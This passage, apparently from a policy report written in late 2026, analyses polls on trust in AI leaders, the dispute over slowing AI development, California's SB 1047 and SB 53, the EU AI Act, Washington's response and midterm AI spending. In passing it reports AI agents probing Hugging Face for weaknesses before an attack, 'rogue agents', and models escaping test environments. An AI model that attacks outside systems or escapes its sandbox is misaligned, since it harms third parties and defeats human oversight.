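| Give themselves more power | 78% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% |
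| Make tasks easier for people | 68% |

The poll covered 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, according to CBS News. At least 49% of respondents must have thought that the companies wanted both power and medical advances. These people see AI companies as capable organisations with partly selfish aims rather than as frauds, and sincere warnings would not change that view.

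Distrust of AI executives also predates September. For each executive named in the August survey of young adults, most respondents did not trust that person to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins reports that 45% of the same respondents expected AI to harm their careers and 60% wanted data-centre construction to slow down. Quinnipiac polled adults of all ages about leaders as a group, so its 74% can't show whether trust fell after the slowdown call.

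Two questions from November are also hard to compare with earlier ones. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), dated 13 November, asked about the leaders of major AI companies. The words "in general" prompt a judgment of character, whereas the August survey asked about responsible conduct on AI. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults in a November Pew survey had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. That is nine points higher than the 24% in Quinnipiac's poll who had at least some trust in AI leaders. But Pew's group includes the heads of companies that people know for phones and online shopping, so the difference doesn't mean that trust recovered.

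Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, just before YouGov's question. The resignation was unrelated to the argument over AI risk, but anyone who answered on 13 November might also have had it in mind. Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated him. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous.

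### Whether the companies slowed down

Outsiders can only partly check Sacks's challenge. Amodei asked companies to slow the rate at which models improve and said that progress would "still seem fast", so a company could release a new model without breaking its word. Checking whether a company has slowed down requires measuring how quickly capabilities grow, but outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, often months after training began.

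Public evidence up to early December shows no sign of a slowdown. On 20 November METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's leading model in July was GPT-5.6, and by mid-November outside testers had a more advanced one, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of this work probably began before Amodei's essay, so the models of 2027 will be a better test.

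The companies also kept raising money. Within four days of the essay, The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI was considering a $1.2 trillion funding round. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Investors usually pay for expected growth, so both companies had a stronger financial reason to keep improving their models after the essay than before it. They could still raise money at a slower pace of development if every competitor slowed too, but a company that expected to slow alone would find that harder to explain to shareholders.

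Some commitments were more concrete. Amodei promised outside evaluators access to Anthropic, and Altman said he would have more to share soon. By 15 September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly working on a joint standards body. People could see these steps as the start of a change in behaviour, but in September they were mostly plans, whereas the climate researchers who regained credibility in Attari and colleagues' experiments had already cut back.

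### Do people accept the warning and distrust the speaker?

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, the danger that Amodei described, and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders like him. At least 47% must therefore have held both views. The overlap would be about 54% if the two views were unrelated, and it could be as high as 73%.

People may separate the message from the messenger, as participants did in the experiments on climate scientists with large houses. If so, the leaders' warnings persuaded people about AI without improving their opinion of the leaders. The polls fit this explanation, but they also fit at least two others.

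People may have formed their worries independently of the leaders. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. Amodei's essay was mainly about the second danger. Most people who were concerned about survival were therefore not repeating his argument, or at least ranked it below an older and more familiar fear. The flat result on harm and good since March also suggests that their worries did not come from the leaders.

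Distrust could also be a cause of the concern. A technology that might be dangerous is more frightening in the hands of people who want more power, and 78% in the CBS poll thought AI companies did. A warning from a distrusted company head could then raise concern because the speaker seems unfit to manage the danger. Concern could also cause distrust, since a person who believes the technology is dangerous has a good reason to distrust a company that keeps building it.

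Cross-tabulating trust in AI leaders with concern about survival would help to choose between these readings. If people who distrust the leaders are much more concerned than people who trust them, distrust and concern probably reinforce each other. If the two groups are about equally concerned, people are judging the warnings separately from the people who give them. Neither result would show that the September statements changed anyone's mind, because researchers would need earlier answers from the same people to show that.

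One result from Quinnipiac's poll supports this reading, whatever caused people's views. It found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Amodei had offered outside checks on his own company, an idea the public viewed much more favorably than it viewed people like him.

### What else could explain the answers

The September statements came at the same time as several other reasons to worry about AI, including the Hugging Face incident, which Amodei used as his main example. On 16 September, the day Politico published its poll, news reports said that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. Quinnipiac introduced its results by mentioning recent warnings about rogue agents. People may have been responding to what the agents did, as Engagious's focus groups seemed to, rather than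 to what company heads said.

An election campaign was also under way. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become a prominent subject in major races before the November midterms, and that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Someone who dislikes the president may say that AI is moving too fast because he has said the opposite. The campaign probably affected answers on pace and regulation more than answers on extinction, which few candidates had reason to raise.

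Worry about jobs was rising independently of the call for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of respondents who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Someone like him could say that AI is developing too fast without having heard of Coxon or Amodei.

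The news may also have reached mostly people who were already worried. In March, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. If mainly people who follow AI closely noticed the dispute, their concern had less room to rise, and the people whose concern could have risen most may have missed it.

Distrust of AI companies extends beyond the United States. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. American politics is therefore less likely to explain all the distrust. The poll can't isolate the effect of the September statements, because British audiences heard many of them too.

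Pollsters could not randomly choose who heard the news, so no poll had a comparison group that missed it. But Trump made his "hoax" remark in the middle of Public First's three days of interviews, so a researcher could still compare people interviewed on 13 September with those interviewed on 15 September. With roughly 690 people a day, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points. People who answer online surveys on the first day may also differ from those who answer on the last, and Trump had already dismissed the fears on 13 September, so only a large difference would be convincing.

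AP-NORC draws its samples from a standing panel, so it could ask the same 2,140 people about the pace of AI again and which statements from Amodei, Huang and Trump they had heard.

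## Conflicting statements and democratic oversight of AI

In the autumn 2026 polls, large majorities of Americans wanted slower AI development and independent safety standards, but in November President Trump was still opposing "robust regulation". Disagreement among insiders might help to explain the gap. An official who hears Bengio and LeCun contradict each other could honestly decide that it is too early to act, while one who never wanted a law could use the disagreement as an excuse. Their public statements would be much the same, so better evidence of their motives comes from what they were doing before the experts spoke, and from other officials who heard the same experts and decided differently.

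### Two bills in California

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it. LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research team. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them contradicting their employers.

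The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which comes close to asking for more evidence first. Twelve days earlier he had told a technology conference that he was weighing "demonstrable" risks against "hypothetical" ones. Hinton and LeCun disagreed about whether the risks were hypothetical.

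The legislators had heard the same experts and passed the bill, so the experts' disagreement alone can't explain the veto. Newsom was also under pressure from the companies and from prominent members of his own party, including Nancy Pelosi. He noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li and other academics to help develop workable rules. In a June 2025 report, their working group recommended requiring AI developers to disclose more, citing the history of tobacco and oil companies that had withheld what they knew about their products. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills.

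| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
| Shutting a model down | Developers must be able to do it fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
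| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | A percentage of the cost of the computing used for training | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and opposition from other companies was milder than in 2024. Experts still disagreed about extinction. Newsom may have signed the bill because it required less than SB 1047, or because a group that included one of SB 1047's best-known opponents had given him guidance he could rely on. Two bills are too few to tell which explanation is right.

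A cheaper rule is easier to justify when experts disagree. Suppose a rule costs C dollars a year and removes a fraction e of the risk of a disaster that would cost L dollars. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of the disaster is above C/(eL). For a disaster costing $500 billion, roughly the scale Amodei warned of in September, a rule that removes a fifth of the risk is worthwhile above a 2% chance if it costs $2 billion a year, and above 0.2% if it costs $200 million. Two insiders who put the chance at 1% and 5% would disagree about the $2 billion rule but agree about the $200 million one. These figures are invented, and a cheap rule such as a disclosure law probably removes less risk than an audit does, but officials often need to know only whether the chance of disaster is above a threshold.

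### The European Union's rules for general models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, mainly to govern particular uses of AI. By autumn 2023 the European Parliament also wanted binding rules for general-purpose models. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, arguing that the risk came from how people used AI and not from the models. Mistral, a French AI start-up, made the same case. Bengio and other researchers who feared catastrophe urged governments to keep binding rules.

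The dispute changed the terms of the law but did not stop it. Under the December 2023 deal, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists loss of control among the risks, which suggests that the warnings had some influence. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign.

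Expert disagreement was at least as public in Brussels as in California. But the EU had spent over two years on the AI Act, and negotiators wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. That work and the deadline probably explain the Act's passage better than anything the experts said. In California, the governor could end the process with a veto.

### Washington from September to November 2026

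The American government opposed new AI rules before the dispute over Amodei's essay began. On 1 September, eleven days before the essay, a White House official said the United States would press other G20 countries not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

Officials then gave several reasons for refusing a slowdown or a law. On 14 September, Trump phoned Huang, who took the call on stage at a conference in California, and called the fears about AI a hoax (Kobie, 2026, *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"*). Trump blamed China and the Democrats for spreading it (The Jerusalem Post, *'China, Democrats hoax'*). The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson called the warnings overstated, arguing that companies could slow down by themselves and that America would lose its lead over China under a moratorium (Roll Call, 2026, *AI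 threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). The same article reports posts in which Trump wrote that he already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

None of these reasons was that experts disagree. Johnson's argument worked better if the company heads agreed, since rivals who all want to slow down don't need a law to make them do it. Trump also asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. When AI bosses ask for regulation, they appear to be speaking against their own interest, which should usually make them more credible, but Trump treated it as suspicious.

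Concern about China fits the government's behaviour better than the other reasons do. On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that he opposed any robust regulation. Days earlier the Commerce Department had issued a rule requiring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, to get an American licence before giving customers advanced American chips. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports both. The administration was evidently willing to restrict the industry when the aim was to hold back China. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on AI safety the day Trump spoke, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*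 (2026). A speech is only weak evidence against the assumption that China would never agree to limits.

It is harder to say how much Trump relied on Huang. According to Business Standard, Huang had an outsized role in White House policy on China and AI, and Trump repeated Huang's view of the warnings while on the phone to him. But a president who already opposes regulation will also tend to call an insider who agrees with him. Trump's position did not change after Huang resigned from Nvidia, a week before the Shenzhen speech, but a week is too short to prove much, and Trump was still defending Huang.

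In response to the warnings, Johnson announced on 15 September that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later Trump, Amodei, Huang, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Meta signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee in each company to read the audit reports. The text left open the possibility of making these steps law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said afterwards that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

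Amodei and Huang could sign the same document because it did not require either of them to concede anything about the danger of AI. Someone who saw only the signing could reasonably have concluded that they had settled their disagreement.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It would report to Trump and his chief of staff and consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. His language changed considerably between "hoax" and "bad elements", and a poll respondent might fairly call that a reversal, but he still refused binding rules in November, as he had on 1 September.

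### Why Congress did not act

Members of Congress had plenty of proposals.

- Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted large developers to publish their plans for catastrophic risk. Their bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.
- Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to run a programme for testing advanced AI, including for loss of control.
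- Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a "kill switch" in powerful models, and a power for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.
- Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The last of these resembles the power over releases that Amodei had asked for in June. On the day of the White House accord, the Senate's bipartisan talks were stalled. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blamed the lack of agreement between the parties, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

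Most of the obstacles members described were about government, so a member could accept every warning Amodei gave and still oppose all four bills. Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked overriding state laws. Senators disagreed about how strict federal standards should be, and John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, pointed to the short calendar and other priorities. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, openly rejected Trump's word "hoax" but still thought the industry should lead.

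Disagreement among insiders may still have mattered in ways that legislators had no reason to mention. A senator who has heard company heads deny the danger may feel less pressure to give up a favourite clause to reach a deal. Lobbying records, drafts and interviews with staff might show such an effect, but press reports can't.

### Money and the midterm elections

AI insiders also contradicted each other through campaign spending. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $79 million from the AI industry's two camps into races for 68 House and Senate seats. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes one network, Leading the Future, as wanting light regulation and a single national standard, and the other, Public First (not the London polling firm), as wanting stronger safeguards.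 Leading the Future's largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, who gave $25 million together. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

OpenAI sent mixed signals. Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace itself while OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against strict rules. These positions are compatible if OpenAI wants to slow down voluntarily but fears legislation. A sceptical voter could also see the donations as better evidence of what OpenAI wants, because they cost more than a post on X.

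The most expensive race was the June primary for a Democratic seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Neither side can claim that the result shows voters accepted its argument, because Public First's candidate lost and the winner also supported safety rules.

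After that the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Republicans backed by either camp mostly lost close races and that Democrats won control of Congress. Those losses are weak evidence about AI's effect on the vote, because the year favoured Democrats. The most the industry spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

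Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People have many reasons to oppose a data centre near their homes that don't depend on whether Hinton or LeCun is right, such as electricity prices, noise and water use. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and systems that "maybe kill us all". His comment links the insiders' warnings to the backlash, but it is a campaigner's interpretation, and the ballot results don't show whether voters were motivated by local concerns or by fear of AI.

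### Doubt as an excuse for delay

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known account of how disagreement can keep governments from acting. It describes how a few prominent American physicists helped industries and think tanks challenge the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. A tobacco company summarised the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." The doubters did not need to win the argument, because as long as the public thought scientists still disagreed, officials could postpone rules and the companies went on selling.

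Applied to AI, the argument is that someone who denies the danger has a much easier task than someone who warns of it. No one can settle a dispute about extinction by waiting to see whether it happens. In some of the experiments, even modest dissent among scientists lowered support for environmental policy. Newsom's distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks shows how an official might use such dissent.

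The comparison with tobacco has two weaknesses. First, tobacco companies' own research had confirmed much of what they denied in public, whereas AI researchers disagreed about catastrophe in anonymous surveys, where they had no public audience to mislead. Second, several heads of AI companies are themselves giving the warnings, but no cigarette maker of the 1960s asked for the government to have the power to block new brands.

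People who accept the comparison with tobacco can rightly reply that an official looking for an excuse does not care whether the doubt is sincere, but American officials in 2026 had other excuses and used them. The parallel is closer on secrecy. Employees who signed the "right to warn" letter complained that companies withhold what they know about their systems, and the Californian working group drew the same lesson from the history of tobacco.

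### Disagreement as information for citizens

Others think that governments and the public are better off seeing experts disagree. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty studied scientists who had to recommend the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. They disagreed and worried that they would lose authority if they admitted it, so they had a reason to present a united position. Readers of such a recommendation can't tell which parts rest on evidence and which are a compromise.

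Experts also have no special authority over how much risk is acceptable. A biologist can estimate how many people a dose of radiation would kill, but whether the benefits of nuclear power justify those deaths is a question for everyone who could be harmed. Similarly, citizens can decide whether faster medical research justifies a 1% chance of catastrophe before researchers agree that the chance is 1%. Americans did roughly this in 2026, when most of them supported safety standards although they had heard insiders call the danger both imminent and imaginary.

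This argument holds only if citizens know how expert opinion is divided, and they rarely learn that from a news story that quotes one warning and one denial. The two insiders quoted may also know things that neither has published.

Citizens also need a way to act on their judgement. The ballot measures gave local voters a say on data centres, but no American voter gets a similar say on whether a company trains or releases a more powerful model. Voters can learn about that question from insiders' disagreements, but they can act on what they learn only by writing to their representatives.

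### Insiders as agenda-setters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that both sides of the insiders' dispute have too much influence. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine how a forecaster could estimate P(doom), the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, but no set of past cases resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, which they think people mistake for measurement when it is expressed as a precise number.

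They argue that a good record on other questions does not make these forecasts reliable, because nobody can test skill at predicting events that have never happened. They cite a forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups had months to exchange arguments but hardly converged. A government's estimate of the danger would be about eight times as high if it relied on the experts rather than the superforecasters.

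Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to favour policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs, such as better defences against cyberattacks and more research to reduce uncertainty. Events in September 2026 support their complaint about influence. Company heads raised the alarm, one company head dismissed it, and company heads signed the accord that followed. None of the signatories represented workers, users or towns with data centres.

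Their case against P(doom) estimates is strong, but a government can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. If it lets companies release models without testing them, it is acting as though the danger were too small to justify the cost of tests. A rough range can be enough to decide on an inexpensive rule, as in the threshold calculation above, but it can be useless for deciding on a worldwide halt that would cost trillions of dollars. Some warnings no longer depend on a P(doom), because models have already escaped from test environments and investigators can examine those escapes like any other accident.

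Narayanan and Kapoor also count as AI insiders here because they study AI for a living, and governments have listened to them too. Their view that AI is a "normal technology" gives officials a respectable reason to reject emergency measures. The midterms showed that insiders don't control the whole agenda. Many voters cared most about data centres, which neither Amodei's essay nor Huang's reply was about.

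### Remedies and the evidence for them

The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to give officials a better guide to advanced AI than conflicting quotations. After the UK's 2023 AI summit, governments commissioned about a hundred experts, chaired by Bengio, to summarise the evidence on the technology's capabilities and risks. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes where experts disagree and makes no policy recommendations. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may act too early on weak evidence or too late if they wait for strong evidence.

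Nobody appears to have tested whether the report changes officials' decisions. The climate experiments suggest that it would correct people's beliefs about what experts think but barely change their support for policies. The report covers both sides, but its chair is one of the best-known people warning about AI, so people who distrust such warnings may discount it.

The evidence for independent audits is better, though it comes from factories. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant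 met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

Under the White House accord, each company is to partner with an independent auditor. This sounds closer to Gujarat's old system than to the improved one, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can drop one who is too strict. Audits could settle disputes in which employees call safeguards weak and the company calls them strong, but not whether AI will be dangerous in 2050. AI auditors also don't yet have anything as clear to measure as smoke from a chimney.

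Whistleblower protection helps with the same kind of dispute. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, and 14% in other industries. Rewards may matter as much as protection, and SB 53 offers only protection. Fraud is also illegal, while training a dangerous model often isn't. The "right to warn" signatories argued in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws would not cover them for this reason.

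Disclosing interests does not always have the intended effect. In the experiments with Dr. Spence, stating his values never reliably increased trust in him. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes a different problem. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it up close, and some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

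Disclosure is still useful to people who have time to check. American law requires super PACs to name their donors, and without that rule reporters could not have shown that Brockman and Amodei were paying opposing campaigns. But campaign groups can also raise money through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counts $29 million in direct spending by pro-AI groups and says the full amount is probably much larger for that reason. A rule that covered nonprofits, and shares held by experts who testify to legislators, would help journalists and committee staff more than it would help television viewers.

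Citizens' assemblies come closest to what defenders of open disagreement want. Participants, chosen by lottery, hear and question opposing experts over several days, then make recommendations. In 2017 Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2019 researchers at Stanford gathered about 500 American voters for a similar long weekend, called America in One Room, and compared them with a group who stayed at home. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the issues that had divided them most.

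Belgium's 2024 panel on AI brought together 60 randomly chosen people over three weekends but had no comparison group. An assembly that questioned Hinton and LeCun together, and polled similar people who had not been invited, would show what citizens make of their conflicting statements when given time to examine them. The findings would depend heavily on who chose the experts, and governments can ignore an assembly's conclusions. France's climate convention produced 149 proposals in 2020, and the next year its members gave the government an average mark of 3.3 out of 10 for its handling of them.
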